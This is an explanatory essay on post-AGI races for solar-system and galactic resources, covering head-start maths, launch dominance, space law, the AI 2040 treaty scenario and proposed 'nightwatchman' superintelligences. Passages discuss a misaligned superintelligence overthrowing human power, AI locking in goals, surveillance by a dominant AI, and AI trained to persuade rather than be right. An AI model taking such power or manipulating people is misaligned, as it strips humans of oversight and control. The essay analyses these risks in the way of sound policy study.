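A country that leads in AI may not lead for long, because rivals can copy or steal what it invents. It could make its lead permanent by taking most of the solar system's energy and metal while it was ahead. Little would then be left for rivals, even once their machines were just as good. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats this as a possible way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

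### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals begin with equal amounts of industry that can copy itself, but one begins earlier. Let L be the length of the lead and d the time the industry takes to double. The leader has completed L ÷ d more doublings, so it is larger by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table shows what a one-year lead is worth.

| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with its rival's | Leader's share once everything is taken |
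|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 74% |
| 1 month | about 4,000 times | 99.98% |

The last column assumes that both rivals draw on the same unowned resources until none are left, and that neither can take anything from the other. If each had its own reserve, the second would reach its limit a year after the first. A lead becomes permanent because the shared supply runs out, whatever the growth rate.

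A leader needs to be about 6.6 doubling times ahead to end up with 99% of the total. That lead is less than seven months if industry doubles monthly, but more than six years if it doubles yearly.

A latecomer can also catch up by starting bigger. Jordan Stone, who favours building a Dyson swarm from asteroids rather than Mercury, calculates that a first mover's solar collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the project had started with $500 million, a rival who noticed it then would need $40 billion to catch up. A large government could afford that, but it might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time. If the collectors' area doubled every month instead, catching up after one year would cost about $2 trillion.

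### How fast industry could double

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that if AI and robots did all the work, physical output would double about once a year instead of once every few decades. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and so show roughly how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more of them. As a simplified illustration, if $100 worth of factories and machines could make $70 worth of new ones each year, and the new ones went to work immediately, the total would double in about a year.

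According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, the estimate stays near one year even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Later growth could be faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. It discusses a case for weekly doubling, at which even a one-month lead would make the leader's industrial base about 20 times as large as that of an otherwise equal rival.

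The tables describe factories on Earth, which have air, water, roads and suppliers nearby. Nobody has such data for an asteroid. If early space industry also doubles about once a year, a one-year lead gives the leader two-thirds of the total, a strong position but not total control. Sudden dominance would require much faster doubling or a much longer lead.

### Three chances to take control

Stone describes three stages at which one actor could take control of humanity's long-term future. The actor could do this on Earth with the most powerful AI or self-copying machines, in the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, or in the galaxy by reaching other stars first. If nobody wins one stage, the contest moves on to the next. Stone guesses that the outcome has about a 70% chance of being settled on Earth, a 30% chance in the solar system, and almost no chance in the galaxy.

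The galaxy gets so little weight because whoever controls the Sun's energy can send more probes, and sooner. That actor could also stop others from leaving the solar system, for example by blocking the laser beam that pushes a rival's spacecraft. If several actors did leave, the distances would probably prevent any one of them from ruling the rest.

Stone thinks construction of a swarm of solar collectors could start between 2035 and 2060, and that even 0.1% of one would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth does. That multiple seems too low, because a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10^23 watts, or about 20 billion times present human energy use. If the collectors turned only a third of that light into power, the multiple would still be about 7 billion.

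Besides the rising price of catching up, Stone gives two reasons why the first mover would have an advantage. First, it might hide what it was doing. Solar collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible to telescopes on Earth when edge-on, and a company could claim that they only powered its mines. Second, it could build closer to the Sun than its rivals and shade their collectors.

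Secrecy is the weaker of the two. Stone gives it only about a 20% chance of working, and only for a short time. One reader pointed out that developing the technology would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Collectors also warm up in sunlight, and infrared telescopes can detect the heat. Shading would matter only late in the contest, since a swarm that blocked 1% of the Sun's light in every direction would reduce the power of those behind it by only 1%.

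### Could the contest end on Earth?

Another reader replied that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could dominate before anyone industrialised space. Energy use could double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight that reaches the planet, although waste heat would stop growth sooner.

Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world explains how a lead could widen during that growth. Today, if two countries grow at the same rate, the one with twice the output keeps twice the output. But if AGI lets countries turn output directly into more workers, larger economies may grow faster. The essay uses the equation

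Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01, so that they first grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years, the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller. After 49 years, it is 51 times the size. A year later, the formula gives an infinite output, so physical limits must take over before then.

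Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. A single country can outgrow all the others only if it begins with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI might design the robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. If AI companies competed to sell advice to German manufacturers, Germans would build the robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. A group that had seized power might do that, as might a bloc of allies that wanted to keep AI from authoritarian rivals.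 A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AIs do the research, because no human staff would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Even a country that dominated the world economy would have a reason to go to space. Other countries would still own their land and the sunlight that falls on it, so they could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. If the leader took 90% of the solar system while it had 90% of world output, the others could never catch up. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the new resources. The head-start formula implies that it could if it also began well before the others.

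A third reader accepts that a one-year lead would be decisive, and concludes that nobody would let a rival gain one. The reader argues that any country able to start would do so at once, just as the United States would never choose to stop growing for a century. Stone answers that countries struggling to survive on Earth might have nothing left to invest in space, so a weaker country that invested hugely could overtake them. Both could be right about different countries, but the reader's argument works only if rivals get the technology at about the same time and have enough rockets to use it.

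### Who can get off the planet

Launch capacity may be the most unequal part of the contest. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's total once its large reusable rocket, Starship, is flying.

The figure is plausible if Starship meets its targets. Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* describes a high-volume scenario, from about 2030, in which Starship flies 300 to 1,000 or more times a year with 100 to 150 tonnes per flight, or at least 30,000 tonnes a year. In the same scenario, China's Long March 5 and Europe's Ariane 6 together carry at most about 760 tonnes a year, which gives Starship between 97% and 99.5% of the three rockets' combined capacity.

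Starship has so far made only about four to six test flights a year. It reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 satellites, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can routinely recover and reuse both stages. China is catching up. According to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026), a state-owned Long March 10B became the first Chinese orbital rocket to land its booster, and the start-up LandSpace recovered a booster a few weeks later. If China flew a 25-tonne rocket 130 times a year, America's share in the low Starship scenario would fall to about 90%. The American government aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

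A hundredfold advantage in launched equipment is again worth 6.6 doublings, so with yearly doubling, a rival with 1% of the capacity would have to start more than six years earlier to keep up. Launch dominance is most valuable in the first few years, because once factories in space make their own parts, most of their mass no longer has to be launched from Earth. According to the Forethought episode, the leader could also take scarce orbital slots and would have more chances to learn from failures.

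The episode also considers whether the United States could lock rivals out of space, perhaps with the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers from the ground or striking American launch sites. Interceptors good enough to stop every cargo rocket might also stop nuclear missiles, and a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

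Debris is a less promising way to close off space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* says that if operators keep breaking traffic rules and clean-up technology improves little, a chain reaction of collisions in orbit is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion. But rockets pass through the crowded orbits quickly, and even a fairly severe chain reaction would add almost nothing to the price of a launch, apart from any lost cargo. Deliberately created debris might delay launches or close some routes for a while. *Could space debris block access to outer space?* suggests stronger shielding and better cargo inspection as defences, but says armed forces may find more effective ways to block launches.

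### Data centres in orbit, and the single company

The first large industry to use sunlight in space may be computing. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, but according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. If Starship stays on schedule, they could match the cost of present-day data centres on Earth within three to five years. They might need 38% more supporting hardware, partly because nobody can replace failed chips.

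The economics of orbital data centres depend on launch prices of around $100 per kilogram, compared with about $3,250 on SpaceX's current Falcon 9. A commenter on Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?* puts the chance of prices falling that far by 2032 at less than 5%. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk*, also questions whether large data centres can stay cool in space, and notes that SpaceX relied on the idea of orbital data centres when it sold shares to the public. Tokos wants the United States to work with other countries on space governance and to take anticompetitive behaviour by the major companies seriously.

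These satellites would all be built in factories on Earth, so a lead in orbital computing would not grow by itself the way a lead in self-copying industry would. It could still concentrate power, because SpaceX launches the rockets and, since acquiring xAI, also develops frontier AI. It may also be unclear how national rules on data centres apply in orbit.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would need a large, fast-growing industrial base as well as rockets. In a scenario from Forethought's essay, an AI company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories while it has a monopoly on the best AI. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the $400 trillion or so that everyone else owns. If they doubled once a year, they would be worth only about $1.7 trillion by then, and overtaking the world would take more than eight years. According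 to the essay, the company is unlikely to succeed because the government would have strong reasons to intervene. A later note adds that success is more plausible if the company's AI has already been through an intelligence explosion.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It leaves all countries free to explore and use space, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. It doesn't make clear whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the metal.

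A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources that they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and its partners launched in 2020, state that extraction is not inherently a form of national appropriation. In practice, Japan and the United States have brought back small amounts of material from asteroids and treated it as theirs, with little protest.

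If a country declared that it owned the asteroid belt, it would plainly break the Outer Space Treaty. A company that mined one asteroid after another and sold the metal would probably have American law on its side at every step, even if it ended up using the whole belt. Opponents could argue that this is appropriation "by means of use". The treaty is even harder to apply to sunlight, because a collector can orbit the Sun and use its light without anyone claiming to own anything. Stone concludes that it is currently legal to seize power by building a Dyson swarm. This conclusion is too confident because no court has ruled on anything similar, but the treaty gives other countries no quick way to stop the construction.

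A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. If its space industry doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold before the withdrawal took effect.

### Deciding now or later

Forethought expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes resources first keeps them indefinitely. Governments could try to replace that rule in several ways.

Governments could start by clarifying which private uses of space break the treaty. This is the smallest step, and it is easiest while nobody has much to lose. MacAskill suggests norms for small projects that would still work for very large ones. For example, a rule that miners own whatever they remove seems harmless for a few tonnes, but would eventually let them own the asteroid belt unless it also capped how much one owner could take. But pressing for clarity could backfire, because the United States has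 a permissive policy and most of the rockets. A clear rule agreed today might simply confirm that whoever seizes something in space owns it, while an unclear treaty at least gives other countries grounds to object.

Governments could instead postpone large-scale extraction, either by banning it or by requiring international approval. MacAskill also suggests restrictions that start only when an intelligence explosion begins or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. People who think the scenario is fantasy would give up little by agreeing to this. But 1% may be too late, because the space economy would then be fewer than seven doublings from matching Earth's. Governments would have more than six years to negotiate if it doubled every year, but only about seven months if it doubled every month. A threshold of 0.01% would give them twice as long. The definition of the space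 economy would also have to exclude services such as satellite television, which have little to do with extracting resources.

A ban needs inspectors who can catch cheating quickly. If they take longer than one doubling time to notice and respond, the cheater's industry will have more than doubled. That hardly matters if the cheater started with a few small machines, because others can still outspend it, but matters a great deal if it started with a large mining company.

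A third possibility is to agree on a division in advance. MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal share, what future people and digital minds should get, how much should remain as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer, but he has no good answers. A bargain between the United States and China could leave most of these questions for later and settle only how much each would control, regardless of which arrived first, so that each would have less reason to hurry.

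Both countries might want such a deal because neither can be sure of winning. The United States leads in launch, but Forethought's discussion of the industrial explosion suggests that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. According to the launch episode, American dominance in space could shape a bargain with China even if no space race happens. A deal would be easiest to enforce while space industry still depended on launch sites and supplies from Earth, which other countries could threaten. Once the leader's factories could supply themselves, the leader might have little reason to honour the deal.

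The remaining option is to wait until after AGI, when AI advisers could help to write better rules. This is reasonable if space industry takes decades to start or doubles only every few years. But MacAskill expects governments to realise that rapid settlement is coming perhaps only a few years before it happens. Few officials now take it seriously, because they think it is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A small group of space lawyers could therefore have unusual influence by drafting proposals before governments want them.

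The best choice for now seems to be a temporary rule that allows small-scale mining but grants nobody permanent ownership of large resources. This would keep asteroid companies in business without requiring anyone to decide today who should own the Sun. MacAskill thinks laws that expire, for example after 20 years, are particularly well suited to space resources. But an industry that doubled every year would grow a millionfold in 20 years, so the rule should instead come up for renewal whenever the total power collected in space passes a set limit.

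## A treaty for the galaxies: AI 2040 and its critics

If the United States and China could agree on how to divide the asteroids, they might also agree on the galaxies. In July 2026, six researchers released the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity divides the galaxies by treaty. They call the scenario "Plan A" and recommend it, though they don't expect governments to follow it. Its later events are their predictions of what would happen if governments did.

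Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project. They report that the researchers give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The decade before the treaty

At the start of the scenario, superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030. The researchers told Axios' *First look* (2026) that people can't prevent it forever but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow it down.

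The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments find an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and jointly raise a limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches the best human experts, and set billions of copies to work on alignment. Around 2040 they give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

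The deal also limits economic growth. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. If that works, neither country will be far enough ahead in 2040 to take the solar system alone, and both will still have a reason to bargain over how to divide space.

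Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hopes others will turn it into something more compelling.

### What the delegates agree

AI 2040 covers the division of space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Alexander, the researchers kept the topic out of the main text because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

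In the epilogue, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty for the whole reachable universe. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical forum post, describes the main terms. People receive claims on resources in space and may sell them for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses making them wait before selling, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses allocating resources in stages, with 10% at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The epilogue mentions a plan to give 10% to people who have behaved altruistically.

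Another reader estimates that each person's claim would be worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. That is about two galaxies.

Owners would have to respect universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. The supplement acknowledges that these rights are hard to define. Superintelligent AI might need a long time to work out exactly which experiences are bad, or whether a bad one is acceptable when a very good life requires it, as love may require some grief.

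Even with these bans, some readers dislike the idea of giving much of the universe to religious and political fanatics. A defender of the plan replied that agreeing to tolerate other religions has worked better than fighting over them, and that settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. But believers could instruct an AI to keep them and their descendants faithful, and communities might compete to show their loyalty this way. The defender expects few to do so, and suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. That rule would probably be as hard to define as the ban on torture.

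### Why rules are hard to enforce between galaxies

A treaty for the galaxies needs someone to enforce it. If one group conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences rather than send help. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers what could still go wrong if defence is so much easier than attack that settlers need hardly fear conquest.

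Settlers might waste resources by racing one another, which the economist Robin Hanson called "burning the cosmic commons" in a 1998 paper. If whoever arrives first keeps a galaxy, every group has a reason to spend more on speed. The energy needed to bring a mass m to speed v is

E = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The table applies this to a journey of a million light years.

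| Speed, as a share of light speed | Joules per kilogram | Years behind a beam of light on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.5 × 10^17 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 6.3 × 10^18 | 100 |

Each step more than triples the energy and saves less time than the one before. But a group that arrives 900 years early still gets the galaxy, so its rivals have to match its speed. In a simple economic model of such contests, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Ten equal competitors then together spend 90% of the prize's value.

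Forethought is unsure how much racing would waste. The Sun takes about 16 billionths of a second to give off enough energy to accelerate a one-kilogram probe to 99.99% of light speed. To use up most of a star, racers would have to launch enormous numbers of probes, make them much heavier, or push them so close to light speed that dust would destroy more of them. In the worst case, the race would favour "locust" groups that want only to acquire and consume.

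A single colony might also be able to destroy everyone else. Jordan Stone has catalogued ways this could happen, all scientifically uncertain. One is false vacuum decay, in which a change in the state of empty space destroys all particles inside a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could trigger it, but if one did, no one would survive to punish it.

Cruelty is another danger. If defence is easy, a colony that tortures digital minds can keep rescuers out as well as conquerors.

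Forethought thinks that with so many colonies, some are bound to do one of these things. Twenty billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each contain 2 × 10^21 stars. Even if every star were settled and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about two billion would.

Honest settlers would have trouble making deals, too. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium for Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. The delay alone might not ruin the deal, because two million years is only 0.2% of a billion-year contract, and a patient Andy would lose more than he gained once Earl stopped cooperating. But Earl may never find out, because from a distance a computer that runs hedonium probably looks much like one that runs copies of Earl.

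### A nightwatchman on every probe

Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and broken contracts. *A Night-Watchman ASI as a First Step Toward a Great Future* proposed giving this narrow job to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. In its main scenario, developers have basically worked out how to align AI, and superintelligence arrives within a year or two of humans still making most important decisions.

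The *AI 2040* supplement briefly suggests putting such a nightwatchman on every probe that leaves to settle another star, to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought turns this suggestion into a fuller proposal:

1. Before any probes leave, people decide on a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. They may have to delay settlement while they think about it, perhaps until technology is nearly as advanced as it can get and they know which dangers to guard against.
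2. Every probe carries a nightwatchman, which keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony that the probe founds. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either aligned with it or too weak to interfere.
3. The nightwatchman lets a probe leave the colony only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys any limits on racing.
4. It stops prohibited activities inside the colony. To do this, it or a delegate it trusts probably has to check what the colony's computers are doing.
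5. If people in different star systems want a binding contract, they can ask their nightwatchmen to monitor and enforce it. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared projects such as research or defence against aliens.
6. Legitimate authorities can update the code, for example after a vote to ban something new or when someone discovers another way to destroy the universe.

Updates would be very slow. A warning from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and a vote among people a billion light years apart would take at least a billion years to count. Because of cosmic expansion, messages sent late enough would never reach the most distant colonies. The original code would therefore have to be nearly right, at least on anything urgent.

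### What could go wrong with the nightwatchmen

Forethought admits that its proposal would lock in rules, possibly bad ones. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could prevent moral and social progress. If it forbids too little, rogue colonies will find ways around it, and if it is too easy to change, they may rewrite it. Forethought argues that the proposal is close to the least lock-in that would prevent a catastrophe. Alternatives such as filling the universe with hedonium, or letting a wise AI make every important decision, would leave people far less choice.

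Identical nightwatchmen could also share a fault. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are in danger. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only about 1% of colonies. Using many designs is therefore safer when the harm stays local, as with a cruel colony, but much more dangerous when a single failure could destroy everything within reach, as with vacuum decay.

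A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its star system, and some people would consider the future worse simply because a machine was watching them. Forethought would limit enforcement to the gravest harms and leave colonies to govern themselves in everything else. Enforcement could also be stricter for serious violations, such as an attempt to trigger vacuum decay, than for minor ones, such as unpaid taxes.

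The surveillance might not have to last forever. Once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them, a disaster in one cannot spread to the others, and the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after that point. But those lives would have no protection from a cruel local ruler.

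Forethought would not trust any government with such powers today, because tools that find terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits on what they enforce. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if such strong guarantees turn out to be impossible.

That condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its written specification, but nobody has yet written a specification of "torture" that covers every possible digital mind. A nightwatchman could therefore follow its specification perfectly and still enforce a faulty definition of torture in every galaxy.

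### Would today's rich own the galaxies?

The epilogue's critic ranks Plan A around the 95th to 99th percentile of how well things might go, but objects that today's distribution of wealth could become permanent ownership of the universe. If people can trade their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy most of the galaxies.

How far this would go depends on the price. One rough estimate, which its author holds weakly, values a typical galaxy at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. The upper figure comes from dividing all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies. At that price, someone with $200 billion could buy 8 million galaxies, or 0.04% of the total; at $250 each, they could buy 4%.

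Another reader doubts that most people would sell, because there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade them. The critic is less optimistic and points to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply. Within a decade a few people controlled the companies. But many of those Russians were poor, and *AI 2040* describes a dividend of $1.6 million per person per year by 2035. People with that income wouldn't have to sell a galaxy to pay for food, though they might still sell too cheaply because they didn't know its value.

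The critic argues that much more than luxury is at stake. A longer life takes more energy, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The physics is right, but the shorter life would still be extraordinarily long. A galaxy gives off about 10^37 joules a second. One second of that output, if it could be stored, would run a 20-watt mind for more than 10^28 years. People with one galaxy would feel poor only if they valued a longer life almost linearly, without limit.

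Inequality would be more dangerous if the richest could use their wealth to change the rules. One commenter argues that property is power, and that people with more will use it to take from people with less, by paying for favourable laws or by force. The critic agrees that this could happen. A nightwatchman that protected property might prevent theft, but it would also protect whatever the rich had acquired legally.

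The prospect of permanent ownership could also do harm long before anyone reaches another galaxy. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a strong reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety measures that delay their reward. The supplement similarly warns that people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position. Reserving 10% for altruists is unlikely to remove this incentive, and people could fake altruism to qualify.

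The critic first suggests forbidding people to sell, mortgage or lease their share for very long periods, much as many countries forbid the sale of organs. This would stop the rich from buying up the universe, but it would also prevent trades that help both sides, such as the moral trade in which people who care only about the Milky Way give up distant galaxies. The critic's second suggestion, a limit on how much any one person could own, might preserve more of those trades.

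The other suggestion is to leave most of the universe unallocated. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and use later competitions or civic processes to assign each additional 1,000-light-year shell. The first shell would contain about 10 million stars, a tiny fraction of one galaxy, so people could correct early mistakes before they divided the rest. But somebody would have to keep settlers out of the unassigned shells.

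Giving each person a share also creates an incentive to make more people. A reader pointed out that someone could clone themselves many times before the next round, or raise descendants who shared all their goals. The critic would count clones as one person and treat forced loyalty in descendants as a violation of their rights. Counting clones as one person works for exact copies, but an authority would still have to decide how different two minds must be before each gets its own share.

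### Would any claim survive superintelligence?

*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the starting assumption of this dispute. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases, that people routinely ignore these rights, and that they last only while someone has the power to defend them. A superintelligence would overthrow the present system of power. Few of its possible goals would lead it to keep humans alive, so there is even less reason to expect it to respect their property rights.

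This is a good reply to anyone who buys shares in an AI company today in the hope of owning a galaxy. It is less damaging to Plan A, which delays superintelligence until people can align it. An aligned AI could be the power that defends property, and nightwatchmen would extend that power to other stars. If alignment fails, neither the treaty nor any other plan for dividing the galaxies will work.

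Even with aligned AI, later generations might not accept the original division. According to the source of the price estimate, if galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power in 1,000 years might declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales. Buyers who expected this would offer less. A division is therefore more likely to last if most people consider it fair, unless the nightwatchmen have orders to uphold it whatever people think.

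### The precedent of the Americas

*Carving Up the Future* compares a fast settlement of cosmic questions to the division of the Americas. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed to divide the non-Christian world along a line, with Spain to the west and Portugal to the east, which is why Brazilians still speak Portuguese. The two countries relied on reports from a single voyage to the Caribbean. They had no maps of the new lands, and people did not yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent.

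The people who already lived in the Americas had no say, and France and England later ignored the line. The deal in *AI 2040* risks similar problems. In Alexander's account, other countries join the US-China deal more or less as observers, without a real vote. Future people and most digital minds could not attend the negotiations.

The best defense of the plan is that it gives people time. Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if trusted AI systems need that long to be sure that superintelligence is safe. A similar delay before dividing the galaxies would lose almost none of them. Allocating resources in stages would also help, but the stages cannot stretch out indefinitely. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final 10% would be allocated after ten billion years, when most of its galaxies would be out of reach unless somebody had already settled them.

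### Why not ask the AI first?

A reader of the supplement asked why the delegates negotiate before asking their AI systems to solve the moral questions. If superintelligence can work out exactly what counts as torture, it can probably solve most other problems in philosophy with a little more time. The delegates could first ask it what the ideal civilisation would look like, then negotiate using its answer.

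One of the plan's authors largely agreed, saying that the AI systems might be able to solve nearly all of these problems and that using them to do so is "basically the right move". The author said the epilogue opens with this point, but the team also wanted to show in detail what the answers might be. The auctions and percentages are therefore better read as examples than as firm recommendations.

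The reader also asked how the AI systems became good at philosophy. The plan seems to treat this skill as something that comes automatically with superintelligence. The author conceded that the skill may be very difficult to produce and may not emerge by default, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The hope in Plan A is that many people will spend years working with AI of roughly human ability and make progress on the problem in that time.

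Those years would help only if people could recognise progress. A mathematician or another program can check each step of an AI's proof, but nobody can check its argument that a billion brief lives are better than a million long ones against a known answer. Developers who reward arguments that people find convincing may train AI to persuade rather than to be right.

Another proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, is to build AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Some readers were surprised by how little of the plan is about it. One reader who favours the idea said that a public plan needs a proposal that an ordinary intelligent person can read in a paragraph and recognise as fair, and that nobody has yet written that paragraph for coherent extrapolated volition. People may also refuse to be bound by the wishes of a future self who has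 become a stranger to them after 1,000 years of reflection.

### What the plan would mean for choices now

Plan A's most urgent proposal is a slowdown that rivals can verify. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years, and has recommended grants to organisations developing it. This work would be useful even without an agreement to divide the galaxies, because it could also support a much more modest agreement on AI safety.

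The plan would also make all AI research public, which would be harder to undo. Governments could not take back published techniques, and one reader warned that these might make AI models that anyone can already download dangerous. Another reader expects that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies rather than inspect them. The scenario leaves out this possibility. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, asks in *Plan A* (2026) for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans, which would make such gaps easier to find.

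Governments can also influence who holds claims before AGI arrives. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that a White House proclamation of 3 November 2026 declared the solar system open to development and "a permanent presence by American citizens". The Outer Space Treaty still bars national claims of sovereignty, but companies with bases and mines will have interests to defend in any later negotiation. This strengthens the case for a temporary rule that no one can permanently own large resources.

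The least developed part of the plan is research on making AI competent at philosophy. Researchers could start by testing whether today's models reach the same moral conclusion when the wording of a question changes, and whether they identify flaws in arguments for conclusions they have already endorsed. A model that failed these tests would be a poor adviser to the delegates, although a model could pass them and still give wrong answers.

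## Whether choices made now can still matter in the far future

A rule for dividing the galaxies is worth writing now only if it still has some effect when settlers arrive. The historical precedents are discouraging. France and England ignored the line that Spain and Portugal drew across the Atlantic, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Anyone who uses far-future resources to argue for present choices needs a reason to expect that this century's choices will last longer.

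### How AI could preserve a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would have to remember the goal exactly, stay motivated to pursue it, and survive its enemies.

Memory is the easiest part. Writing records only some of what its author thought, so readers of the Bible can only guess what its writers would have said about technologies invented since. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind, or a scan of a human one, and question it about each new case. Computers can also correct errors in the stored data. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and the computer always restores the value that most copies share. With three copies, the chance of a lasting error is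 0.03% per check. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

Keeping an AI's motivation stable is harder, because the AI has to keep learning, and learning might change what it wants. The institution could restart the original AI from storage whenever a difficult question came up, tell it the relevant facts and let it decide. Several restarted copies, briefed in different ways, could debate and vote. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy that might change its mind.

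An institution's survival depends on its power. One that controlled nearly all weapons and industry could watch everyone else and stop them from building a rival, though aliens might still defeat it and usable energy would eventually run out.

The three researchers are less sure about motivation than about memory and survival, since nobody can list every possible cause of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They don't predict that anyone will build such a society, and their claim that people could do so assumes that AI can be aligned. If alignment fails, an AI with other goals may take over, which would be just as hard to undo.

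### Seven routes to a lasting effect

MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that lasting effects are fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes. He describes four technologies that would give people more control over the future:

- AI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. Restarting the original AI would be like letting the US Supreme Court question James Madison.
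- People might stop dying of old age. An immortal Stalin could have stayed in power and staffed his government and army with copies of himself.
- Rulers or parents could design the values of the next generation. A dictator whose subjects were designed to be loyal would not need secret police.
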